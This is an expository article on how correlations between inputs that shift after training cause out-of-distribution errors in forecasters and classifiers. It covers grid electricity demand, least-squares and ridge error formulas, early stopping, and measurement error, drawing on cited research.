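# Spurious correlation between inputs as a cause of out-of-distribution failure in learned forecasters

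## Correlated inputs, and what changes when a forecaster is put to use

People who make forecasts usually work with inputs that move together. A grid operator, for example, predicts electricity demand from inputs that include temperature and daylight, and in an ordinary year both fall through the autumn and rise again in spring. A model fitted to ordinary years can predict well without separating the effect of cold from the effect of darkness. In a warm winter, the evenings are as dark as usual but the air is mild, and the model's error may rise far above anything its builders saw in testing.

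A *forecaster* is a model fitted to past data to predict a future or unobserved value. It may be a regression with a handful of coefficients, a neural network, or a very large model trained on thousands of other series. The value it predicts is the *target*, and the variables it predicts from are its *inputs*. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* lists predictors, features, drivers and explanatory variables as other names for inputs, and statisticians also call them covariates. Real forecasters tend to have many inputs. *Energy Forecasting* (Walsh, 2024), a set of slides from Britain's electricity system operator, lists weather, time of year, day of the week, school holidays, time-of-use tariffs and a dozen more. Two inputs, temperature and daylight, are enough to show the problem.

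*Correlation* measures how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 (one falls whenever the other rises) to +1. The *training correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two inputs in the data used to fit the forecaster. The *test correlation*, ρ-test, is the correlation between the same inputs in the data it is later used or tested on. A *correlation shift* is a difference between ρ and ρ-test.

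In *Assessing the Shortfall Risk of GB Electricity Grid using Shifts in Winter*, Bhattacharya, Dent and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to Britain's daily peak electricity demand over the winters from 2009–10 to 2019–20. In their model, each extra degree Celsius lowers the peak by about 562 MW. A separate curve in the date, which they attribute mainly to lighting, adds roughly 1,250 MW between the start of November and early January. If the temperature falls by 5 °C between those two dates, the model predicts a rise of about 4,050 MW, with about 2,800 MW due to cold and 1,250 MW due to darkness. A cruder forecaster that attributes the whole rise to temperature, at 810 MW per degree, predicts the same total. The two forecasters are hard to tell apart as long as cold and darkness increase together. But if early January is as mild as early November, the first forecaster still predicts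 the extra 1,250 MW, while the cruder one predicts no rise and falls short by about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Before anyone relies on a forecaster, its builders normally estimate its error by setting aside part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and averaging the squared differences between forecast and outcome on the *held-out data*. The interpretation of that average depends on where the held-out data came from. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls a test *in-distribution* when the process that generated the test examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. If a translation system is trained on United Nations documents, testing it on new United Nations documents is in-distribution, while testing it on requests from ordinary users is out-of-distribution.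 If cold and darkness were correlated as usual in all eleven British winters, holding out three of them gives an in-distribution error, and the cruder forecaster may look nearly as good as the better one.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

The correlation between two inputs is a fact about the inputs alone. For example, we cannot infer how much electricity people use from the fact that temperature and daylight rise and fall together.

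The correlation between an input and the target is a different quantity, and people often use it to choose inputs. *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting using Time-Frequency Representations* (2026) reports rank correlations between temperature and hourly heat demand that are typically below −0.9. The correlation was extremely strong between the long-term trends of the two series, but only weak to moderate between the residuals left after removing the trends and repeating cycles. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from slow movement over the year, which many other variables share. A correlation with the target can even have the wrong sign. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction*, studied two years of hourly load from the northern Great Plains and found a correlation of −0.07 between humidity and demand, although humid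 air increases the need for cooling. Humidity peaks at about six in the morning, when most people are not yet using much power. After the researchers adjusted for the hour, humidity and demand rose together on hot days.

The *mechanism* is how the inputs produce the target, such as how many megawatts a colder evening adds, everything else being equal. It can also change. Bhattacharya and colleagues model a future Britain with more electric heating by raising the temperature sensitivity from about 0.6 GW per degree to 1.2 or 2.0. The same cold evening then brings two or three times the extra demand, and no forecaster fitted to the old winters could have learned this from its data.

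People mix these quantities up largely because they interact. Scale temperature *T* and daylight *D* so that each has mean zero and variance one, and let demand equal *aT* + *bD* plus noise. Regressing demand on temperature alone gives a slope of *a* + *bρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between *T* and *D*. If *a* and *b* are both −1, the slope is −1.9 when *ρ* is 0.9 and −1 when *ρ* is 0, so the apparent effect of temperature nearly halves even though the mechanism is unchanged. A weaker link between an input and the target therefore does not show that the mechanism has changed, because the inputs may only have become less correlated.

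In machine learning, a *covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, and a *conditional shift* is a change in the distribution of the target given the inputs. (Some writers speak of covariate shift only when the conditional distribution stays fixed.) In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured both in a benchmark for predicting the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, with data from 207 measurement towers. For covariate shift, they trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The better the classifier did, the larger the shift. For conditional shift, they reweighted the test data until its inputs resembled the training inputs, then measured the remaining error. Covariate shift grew steadily as they moved from later years at known sites, to new sites, to the hottest sites. Conditional shift did not follow this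 order, so one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

A correlation shift is a kind of covariate shift, because the distribution of the inputs includes how they vary jointly. It is hard to notice because each input can stay within its usual range while the combination is unusual. In the mild January, for example, the temperature is one that every November has had, and the daylight is normal for January. Ecologists, who have to project species models into future climates, call correlation shift "collinearity shift". In *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng distinguish it from predictor novelty, in which an input leaves its training range. Checking each input's minimum and maximum can catch predictor novelty, but not a case like the mild January.

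### Where the correlations come from

Correlation between inputs probably comes most often from a *common cause*, or confounder, which is a variable that influences them both. Season, for example, drives temperature and daylight. Ma and colleagues draw a graph in which hour and month act on temperature, humidity and sunshine, and all of these act on demand through heating and cooling, lighting and daily routine. They also compared two versions of their model. One fitted temperature first and then used the hour to explain what was left, while the other fitted the two together. The first version's temperature coefficients deviated by 47.8 per cent from the second's, and its average percentage error on the following year was 12.5 per cent worse. Midday in summer is both hot and busy, so the first version's temperature coefficients included demand that came from people being at work.

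An operator who sets one input in response to another also creates a correlation between them. If an electricity supplier raises its evening price whenever the weather turns cold, price and temperature will be correlated in its records. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, models this situation with a background variable that affects both the outcome and the control (a price, a dose, the setting of a machine). Its effect on the control has strength α. Setting α to zero gives *randomised data*, in which the control varies independently of the background variable, as in an experiment. A problem arises when the supplier uses the forecaster to predict what a different price would do. Choosing the price freely is an *intervention*, and it removes the link between price and weather that held throughout the training data. The way the supplier uses the forecaster therefore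 directly causes the correlation shift.

Operators can also strengthen a correlation between inputs. According to Walsh, the British system operator uses weather forecasts up to fourteen days ahead and seasonal average weather beyond that. A seasonal average depends only on the date, so beyond fourteen days the temperature input tracks the date more closely than real temperatures do.

Data selection is a third source of correlation. Arjovsky describes an image classifier that must tell cows from camels. In the photographs people collected, most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so background correlates with animal, and the classifier fails on a cow at the beach. The measurement towers in the data of Fries and colleagues are dense in Europe and North America and sparse elsewhere, because their placement depended on local interest and money. Selection can also depend on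 the target. If an analyst keeps only days of high demand, a mild day is included only if something else, such as darkness, raised demand, and a bright day is included only if it was cold. Among the days that remain, the usual link between warmth and light weakens and may reverse.

Finally, inputs can correlate by chance, especially when they change slowly. Any two series that drift over a few years will correlate, whatever they measure, because a drift contains very few independent observations. In the British data, the part of peak demand that neither weather nor calendar explains fell by about 6.9 GW between 2010–11 and 2019–20. Anything that grew steadily over that decade correlates strongly with that fall, and with everything else that grew. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives a simulated example of a misleading correlation. Two series correlated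 at −0.49, although the first had no causal effect on the second. When the authors set the first series by hand, the second stayed at about −0.06, while a standard regression forecaster predicted −0.99. The authors chose this case as an illustration, and a common cause may explain the correlation, so it is weak evidence of how often chance correlations alone cause forecast errors.

For forecasting, a correlation from any of these sources is *spurious* if no mechanism guarantees that it will hold when the forecaster is used. The correlation between temperature and daylight has a real astronomical cause, but it is still spurious in this sense because a particular January can be warm.

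### Why a correlation shift should do no harm

It would be natural to conclude that correlated inputs are dangerous in themselves. The usual textbook advice is close to the opposite. *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, tells readers that if they use good software, do not care about the separate contribution of each input, and keep future inputs within their historical ranges, "multicollinearity is not a problem". (It makes an exception for scenario forecasts, which should respect the relationships between inputs.)

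A sound argument supports this advice. Let *f* be the true rule that gives the average target for each pair of inputs, and let *g* be the rule the forecaster uses. The mean squared error is the variance of the noise, which no forecaster could remove, plus the *excess error*, which is the average of (*g* − *f*)² over the pairs that occur in use. If *g* equals *f* everywhere, the excess error is zero whichever pairs occur. A correlation shift with a fixed mechanism changes only how often each pair occurs, so it can increase the excess error only if *g* already differs from *f* for some pairs.

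In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, prediction errors doubled when the correlation between inputs changed by more than 0.9, even though the rule linking inputs to target was the same in training and testing. Another factor must also contribute each time a forecaster fails in this way. According to Arjovsky, ordinary fitting will recover the average target for given inputs if that average stays the same across settings, the settings share the same possible inputs, the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough. A failure therefore means that at least one of these conditions is false.

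The simplest case is too little data. Eleven winters contain well over a thousand days, but only the days when temperature is unusual for the amount of daylight help to separate the effects of the two. At a correlation of 0.95, daylight accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance in temperature, so the forecaster has only the remaining tenth from which to learn separate weights. It may estimate the combined effect nearly correctly but divide it badly between the two inputs.

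Deliberately shrinking weights produces a similar error. Many fitting methods penalise large weights because this usually lowers in-distribution error. When the penalty is on squared weights, two weights of one half incur a smaller penalty than a single weight of one, so the fit spreads an effect across correlated inputs even if only one of them is a cause. Arjovsky points out that more data does not necessarily fix this if the penalty remains. He also argues that large neural networks do something similar without an explicit penalty. With more parameters than examples, many settings of the network fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training procedure tends towards the simplest of them, which may recognise a cow by the texture of grass instead of by the cow's shape. A model that is too rigid, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, has a related fault, because its best fit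 depends on which inputs were common in training.

Even a forecaster with ample data and no penalty has no evidence about input combinations it has never seen. Ma and colleagues reasonably let the effect of temperature vary by month, since demand responds more strongly to temperature in summer and winter than in spring and autumn. But a forecaster with a separate temperature effect for January has learned it from Januaries that were mostly cold, so its prediction for a very mild one depends on the shape of curve its builders assumed. If that assumption is right, as when the true effects and the model are both linear, the forecast can still be good.

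The last ingredient is a cause that is missing or badly measured. If the forecaster's inputs don't include the date or the hours of daylight, temperature becomes a *proxy* for darkness, meaning that it carries information about a cause the model lacks. Poor measurement has a similar but milder effect. Ma and colleagues, for instance, use the weather at one location to represent their whole region. Where such a reading is inaccurate, the model can shift part of its weight to any better-measured input that moves with the true temperature. Unlimited data does not help, because relying on the proxy gives the best available predictions as long as the correlation lasts. A missing or badly measured cause also blurs the distinction between covariate and conditional shift. Fries and colleagues attribute part of the conditional shift in their data to soil and undergrowth, which affect the exchange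 of carbon and water but are only partly observed. Even if the physics is identical at two sites, the relation between the measured inputs and the target will differ if the soil does.

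## Estimating the damage when every cause is measured

A forecaster that receives every cause of its target can still fail after a correlation shift, because it estimates its weights from limited data. A short formula gives the expected size of the failure for least squares with two inputs.

### Two inputs and a limited sample

Let the target be *y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + noise. Both inputs have mean zero and variance one. The noise has variance *s*² and is independent across observations. Least squares chooses the two weights that minimise the sum of squared errors over *n* training observations. In formulas, *r* stands for the test correlation ρ-test, whose hyphen could be mistaken for a minus sign.

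1. Put the training inputs in a table *X* with *n* rows and two columns. The fitted weights miss the true ones by *d* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*e*, where *e* holds the *n* noise values. The noise averages to zero, so *d* does too, and its covariance matrix is *s*²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹.
2. *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* is the covariance matrix of the inputs in this particular sample. Replace it with Σ-train, the covariance matrix of the process that generated the sample, which has ones on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. The covariance matrix of *d* becomes (*s*²/*n*) Σ-train⁻¹.
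3. For a new pair of inputs *x*, the forecast differs from the true rule by *x*ᵀ*d*. The average square of this difference, over the pairs that occur in use, is *d*ᵀ Σ-test *d*, where Σ-test has *r* in place of ρ.
4. Averaging over the training noise gives an expected excess error of (*s*²/*n*) × trace(Σ-test Σ-train⁻¹). The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

The inverse of Σ-train has 1/(1 − ρ²) on the diagonal and −ρ/(1 − ρ²) elsewhere. Each diagonal entry of the product is therefore (1 − ρ*r*)/(1 − ρ²), and

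expected excess error = (*s*²/*n*) × 2(1 − ρ*r*)/(1 − ρ²).

When *r* equals ρ, the fraction cancels and the excess is 2*s*²/*n*, however strong the correlation is. This is why held-out data from the training period do not reveal the problem. The true weights do not appear in the formula, so the excess is the same whether one input is a cause or both are.

With 200 observations, a noise variance of 1 and a training correlation of 0.99, the expected excess error is 0.01 in distribution, about 0.50 at a test correlation of 0, and about 1.0 at −0.99. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 GW, the root mean squared error of the forecasts is 1.00 GW in distribution, 1.23 GW at a test correlation of 0, and 1.41 GW at −0.99. The excess error grows a hundredfold between the first case and the last, but the root mean squared error grows by only two-fifths because noise accounts for nearly all of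 the in-distribution error.

| Training correlation | Excess in distribution | Excess at test correlation 0 | Excess when the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 5.0 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.5 between inputs in training does almost no harm, and most of the harm occurs above 0.9. The excess error also depends on the direction of the shift, and it falls slightly if the inputs become even more closely correlated in use.

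It helps to replace the two inputs with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. In matrix terms these are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the eigenvectors of Σ-train, and their variances are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The formula then splits into two parts:

(*s*²/*n*) × [(1 + *r*)/(1 + ρ) + (1 − *r*)/(1 − ρ)].

Each part of the excess includes the ratio of a direction's variance in use to its variance in training. At ρ = 0.99, the sum has a training variance of 1.99 and the difference only 0.01, so the inputs' combined effect can be estimated much more precisely than the split between them. At a test correlation of 0, the sum contributes 0.0025 to the excess and the difference contributes 0.50. If the true weights are 1 and 0, a fit of 1.5 and −0.5 would not be unusual. Those weights have the correct total, so the fit produces errors only when the two inputs differ.

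Only step 2 is approximate. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (Xu and Tibshirani, 2022) gives the exact version, which uses the covariance matrix of the actual training sample. For normally distributed inputs, averaging the exact version over many training samples amounts to replacing *n* with *n* − 3, a change of about 1.5 per cent here. Chance differences between training samples matter far more. At a test correlation of 0, nearly all of the excess comes from a single squared error in the split, so half of all fits have an excess below about 0.23, while about one in twenty exceeds 1.9.

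This damage shrinks with more data. With 20,000 observations instead of 200, the excess at a test correlation of 0 falls from 0.50 to 0.005. It remains about fifty times the in-distribution excess, so the forecaster needs roughly fifty times as many observations to do as well on uncorrelated inputs as it does in distribution. Ten years of daily data may contain much less information than the same number of independent observations, because errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar.

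The same quantity, with Fisher information matrices in place of covariance matrices, governs the error of a much wider class of models. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied maximum likelihood, a general fitting method that coincides with least squares when the noise is normal. They proved that, with enough data and a model of the right form, its excess error is at most of the order of trace(test information × inverse training information)/*n*. They also proved that no method using only the training data can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case over a range of possible true parameters. A builder who knows something about the true weights, for example that one of them is zero, may do better.

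In one of their examples, both the average and the spread of the inputs change. The two-input formula extends in the same way. Suppose temperature averages one standard deviation above normal for a whole season while daylight is normal. At ρ = 0.99, this adds 1/(1 − ρ²) to the trace, or about 0.25 to the excess error with 200 observations, even if temperature and daylight still vary together around their averages for that season.

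### Shrinkage, which more data may not cure

*Ridge regression*, a standard way of shrinking weights, minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. To separate the penalty's effect from sampling noise, suppose the training data are unlimited. The target is *x*₁ plus noise, so the right weights are 1 and 0, and the correlation between the two inputs in training is 0.98.

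Even with unlimited data on both inputs, ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.56 to the input that affects the outcome and 0.39 to the input that has no effect. The excess error is about 0.009 in distribution, 0.35 at a test correlation of 0 and 0.69 at −0.98.

Ridge regression moves weight from the first input to the second because it shrinks the weight along their difference, the only component that distinguishes them, much more than the weight along their sum. It multiplies the true weight along each direction by *v*/(*v* + λ), where *v* is the direction's variance. This factor is 1.98/2.08, or 0.95, for the sum and 0.02/0.12, or 0.17, for the difference. The true weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so keeping 95 per cent of the first half and 17 per cent of the second gives (0.56, 0.39).

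Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make the same argument for linear classifiers. They rewrite the penalty in *whitened* coordinates, which rescale the data so that every direction has variance one. In those coordinates the penalty on each direction is its squared weight divided by its original variance. In the example above, the difference therefore bears a penalty 99 times as heavy as the sum does. If we whiten the two inputs before applying the same ridge penalty, the weights become 0.91 and 0, and the excess error is 0.008 at every test correlation. (With limited data this has a cost, since whitening also amplifies the noise in the poorly measured direction.)

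The ridge error persists with more data only if the penalty per observation stays the same. A builder who tunes λ on held-out data will usually lower it as the sample grows. With 200 observations and a noise variance of 1, the best in-distribution penalty in this example is 0.01 by the formula for ridge error, a tenth of the value above. That penalty is also the best at every other test correlation. At a test correlation of 0 it gives an excess of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plain least squares and 0.36 for λ = 0.1. A modest penalty can therefore help even after a correlation shift, because the data determine the split of weight between the correlated inputs poorly and the penalty reduces the variance of that split.

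The two best penalties coincide only because the true weights, (1, 0), are spread evenly over the sum and the difference. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that if the true weights are random and favour no direction, the best penalty does not depend on the covariance of the test inputs. If the true weights are fixed, the best penalty can depend on that covariance. With more inputs than observations, the best penalty under covariate shift may even be negative, which rewards large weights. With fewer inputs than observations and an unchanged mechanism, it is never negative.

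A forecaster with hundreds of inputs is harder to protect. If the number of observations per input stays limited, the best penalty does not become negligible as the data set grows. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this case for linear regression with two blocks of inputs, one causal and one only correlated with it. They measure the forecaster's dependence on the non-causal block by giving it that block from one example and the causal block from an unrelated example. They then compute the covariance between its forecast and the target of the first example, which can only come through the non-causal inputs.

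For unpenalised least squares, the average of this measure is zero. With a ridge penalty it is positive, rising with λ up to a point and then falling as the penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero. In the two-input example above, the weight on the non-cause peaks at 0.41 when λ is about 0.20. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in the range where the dependence is still rising, provided that the causal inputs are uncorrelated and there are enough observations per input. Tuning on held-out data therefore produces some dependence on the non-causal inputs, which helps in distribution because those inputs are informative there.

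This result is consistent with the finding that a tuned penalty can reduce error after a shift, because the two calculations measure different things. Weights of +0.5 and −0.5 on a non-cause cancel when the dependence is averaged, but both add to the excess error. Removing the penalty eliminates the systematic error but brings back the random error, and which is worse depends on the sample size.

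A model can behave as if it had a penalty even when none was set. Bombari and Mondelli studied *random-features* models, neural networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer. When such a model has many more parameters than training examples, its predictions approach those of a linear ridge regression with a positive penalty, whose size depends on how curved the network's activation function is. They tested two activation functions with 2,000 examples and no explicit penalty. The tanh function had an effective penalty of about 0.05 and produced a clear dependence on the non-causal inputs. A nearly linear function had an effective penalty of about 0.005 and produced almost no dependence. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks to recognise coloured digits and to tell boats from trucks, and these still depended on colour or background with little or no explicit penalty.

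### Stopping early

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Builders commonly stop training when error on held-out data no longer improves. Stopping at that point has nearly the same effect as ridge regression in the two-input example.

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.1. Each step reduces the remaining error along each direction by a share equal to the step size times the direction's variance. At a correlation of 0.98, that share is 19.8 per cent for the sum and 0.2 per cent for the difference, so gradient descent needs about 21 steps to learn 99 per cent of the true weight on the sum and about 2,300 steps for the difference.

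After 100 steps the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. The excess error is 0.007 in distribution, 0.34 at a test correlation of 0, and 0.66 at one of −0.98. The in-distribution excess falls from 1 to about 0.009 within the first 21 steps and then hardly changes. Correcting the weights would take thousands more steps and could only remove that last 0.009, so a builder watching the in-distribution excess could easily mistake the plateau for convergence, especially when the noise variance is 1.

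Training for longer corrects the split if there is plenty of data. In a small sample, it brings the weights closer to the plain least-squares fit, which has the random error described earlier. Choosing when to stop is therefore much like choosing a ridge penalty, as Bombari and Mondelli also note.

### Inputs that never separate

If the training correlation is exactly 1, the two inputs are always equal and the least-squares formula divides by zero. Any two weights with the right sum fit the training data equally well. When the true weights are 1 and 0, a forecaster with weights *c* and 1 − *c* has no excess error in distribution for any value of *c*. When the correlation changes to *r* in use, its excess error is 2(1 − *c*)²(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0, the excess error is 0 when *c* = 1, 0.5 when the forecaster splits the effect equally, and 2 when it gives all the weight to the wrong input.

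More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these forecasters, so the fitting method determines which one is learned. Gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a very small penalty both produce equal weights. Some regression programs drop one of the inputs, and which one may depend only on column order. The theorems of Ge and colleagues do not cover this case, because they require training data that carry some information about every parameter.

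Perfect dependence can easily arise in practice. For example, suppose an operator trains a demand forecaster on the date and the seasonal average temperature. The temperature is then an exact function of the date, so the forecaster cannot learn from those data how an unusually warm January affects demand.

A flexible model can have much the same problem when the correlation is below 1. With standard normal inputs and a training correlation of 0.99, the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A band of three standard deviations on either side of zero contains 99.7 per cent of training pairs. If the correlation drops to 0 in use, about three-quarters of the new pairs fall outside that band, even though each input's own distribution is unchanged. The pair (1, −1) is ordinary when the inputs are independent, but it lies about 14 standard deviations from the centre of the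 band, so no realistic training set will contain one like it.

A linear model applies its fitted rule to such pairs and can do well if the true rule is also linear. Other models treat these pairs differently. A nearest-neighbour forecaster predicts the average outcome of the most similar training examples. The examples nearest to a new pair lie close to the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, around the point where both inputs equal the new pair's average. If the target is *x*₁, the forecast is therefore about (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, and the excess error is about (1 − *r*)/2. At a test correlation of 0, this is 0.5, the same as for equal weights under perfect correlation. A decision tree, which divides the data at thresholds, can split on either input with almost the same gain, so chance variation in the sample often determines which one it uses. There is no comparable general formula for neural networks.

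An assumption about the true rule can sometimes replace the missing data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes a theory in which a forecaster can generalise even when training and test data differ completely on irrelevant inputs, as long as the true rule uses only a few inputs. This assumption does not help when two inputs are perfectly correlated, because the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use one input and fit the training data equally well.

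Linear models have a related problem when the true relationship is curved. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) assume that the forecaster receives every cause but omits some nonlinear effect of those causes. Suppose electricity demand rises with cold only below 15 °C, and the forecaster fits a straight line to temperature. If gas sales also rise only below 15 °C, they match the bend that the line misses. Least squares will then give weight to gas sales even if they have no effect on electricity demand. That weight improves forecasts as long as gas sales follow temperature in the usual way, and more data will not remove it.

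Ge and colleagues confirm that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the model has the wrong form. Weighting the training examples to resemble the test data can correct this, but their guarantee for weighting requires a limit on how many times more common any combination of inputs is in the test data than in the training data. No such limit exists when the correlation between normally distributed inputs falls from 0.99 in training to 0 in the test data.

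### Geometric and statistical skew in classifiers

Much of the theory about spurious correlation concerns classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use an unreliable input even when a reliable one is enough to predict every label correctly. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the reliable inputs determine the label, their distribution does not change, and the unreliable input takes only two values during training, such as a green or yellow background behind a cow or camel. They found two causes of failure.

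The first is *geometric skew*, which concerns the *max-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In real image data, classifying more examples by shape takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more difficult examples. Suppose most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can use shape for every image, which takes large weights, or it can use background for the majority and add just enough shape information to handle the few exceptions. The second solution has smaller weights in total, so it is the one max-margin training produces.

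Nagarajan and colleagues derived bounds on the background weight from this. Let *q* be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background input is +1 or −1, its weight is between 1 − 2√*q* and 1/*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then changes a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had a score of 1. If *q* is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the background weight close to zero.

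Their main test of the idea used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed each image through 50,000 random features and added a two-valued input. They varied how often this input matched the class during training, and at test time they made it always disagree. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation increased.

Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in a ResNet, a standard deep network for images. In one experiment they drew lines through photographs from ten classes, with a colour pattern that matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent or more when the correlation changed. In another, they tinted pictures of cats and dogs without regard to the animal. About 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish and the rest were bluish. On a test set of greenish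 pictures, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent or more, although tint and label had never been correlated. They traced this to the difference between the blue and green channels. In bluish pictures that difference is a rescaled copy of the image and helps to identify the animal, but in greenish pictures its sign reverses. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish. Someone who checks a forecaster with a table of correlations between named inputs can therefore miss a combination of inputs that matters.

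*Statistical skew* arises from training for a limited time. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate it with a data set with only four kinds of example, one for each combination of shape and background. The max-margin classifier for this data ignores the background, and gradient descent approaches that classifier if it runs forever. But its early steps give weight to anything correlated with the label, and later steps remove that weight extremely slowly. When the background agrees with the label in 90 per cent of examples, their solution for the exponential loss, a common training objective, puts the background weight at 26 per cent of the shape weight after 100 units of training time, 13 per cent after 10,000 and 8 per cent after a million.

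To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the unreliable input agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They trained one network on this balanced set and another on a set where they had duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot create geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to a change in the correlation, for both digits and photographs. The ResNet trained on balanced photographs was still not completely robust. The researchers suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn, which their theory for linear classifiers does not cover.

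These results apply only in part to forecasters. With squared error and the same four kinds of example, the weight on the background would fall below a hundred-millionth within 100 units of training time, because the correlation between background and shape is only 0.8. The very slow correction comes from the training objectives used for classification. A forecaster trained on squared error has a similar problem only when its inputs are so closely correlated that the difference between them hardly varies. Geometric skew has a closer counterpart in regression, because a ridge penalty also favours small total weights. Bombari and Mondelli's analysis of random-features models shows how a large model can be biased towards small weights without an explicit penalty.

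More recent theory also casts doubt on one proposed remedy. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest penalising squared weights to counter statistical skew, because this makes gradient descent approach the max-margin classifier much faster. But Holstege and colleagues show that a fixed penalty of this kind favours directions with large variance, and Bombari and Mondelli show that in regression it makes the model depend on the spurious input, which plain least squares does not do on average. The remedy may still work for classifiers if the penalty is very small and there is no geometric skew, but for a forecaster trained on squared error, a stronger penalty can make the problem worse.

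## When a cause is missing or badly measured

When a cause is missing or badly measured, the best rule for the training data can give weight to an input that has no effect on the target. More training data only brings the forecaster closer to that rule.

### A cause measured with error

Let the target be *x*₁ plus noise. The forecaster receives two inputs. The first is a reading equal to *x*₁ plus a measurement error with variance 0.25. The second is *x*₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁ but no effect on the target. Both *x*₁ and *x*₂ have mean zero and variance one, and the measurement error is independent of everything else. For example, the target could be electricity demand and *x*₁ how cold a region is. The reading could then come from a single weather station, and *x*₂ could be gas sales, which rise in cold weather but do not affect electricity demand.

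The forecaster has two estimates of *x*₁. The reading has an error variance of 0.25, and 0.9*x*₂ has an error variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the reading gets a weight of 0.19/0.44, or 0.43, and 0.9*x*₂ gets 0.57. The weight on *x*₂ itself is 0.9 × 0.57, or 0.51. This means *x*₂, which has no effect on the target, gets more weight than the reading of *x*₁, the target's only cause.

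Call the two weights *a* and *b*, and let *r* again be the test correlation, here between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The excess error is

(1 − *a*)² + 0.25*a*² + *b*² − 2(1 − *a*)*br* ≈ 0.631 − 0.581*r*.

Excess error compares the forecast with the true rule, which uses *x*₁ itself, so even the best possible forecaster has some. A forecaster that uses only the reading gives it a weight of 0.8 and has an excess error of 0.20 whatever *r* is. Predicting the average every time gives an excess error of 1.0, the variance of *x*₁.

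| Test correlation | Reading and *x*₂, fitted at 0.9 | Reading alone | Reading and *x*₂, refitted at the test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.9 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Including *x*₂ reduces the error when the test correlation is above about 0.74 and increases it below that, so a fairly small drop from 0.9 cancels the benefit. The builder never sees *x*₁, so the correlation to watch is the one between *x*₂ and the reading, which is about 0.80 in training and 0.66 at break-even. Once the test correlation falls below about −0.64, the forecaster does worse than predicting the average. The last column shows that *x*₂ is as informative at −0.9 as at 0.9, but at −0.9 a forecaster fitted at 0.9 adds its contribution with the wrong sign.

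These numbers do not depend on the size of the training sample, because they describe the weights that least squares reaches with unlimited data. When both inputs were measured exactly, more data reduced the excess error at a test correlation of 0, but here the excess error stays at 0.63. A more flexible model does not help either if all the variables are normally distributed, because the average target for given inputs is then exactly this weighted sum. A neural network with enough data would learn the same rule. Ridge regression also leaves a positive weight on *x*₂ at every penalty.

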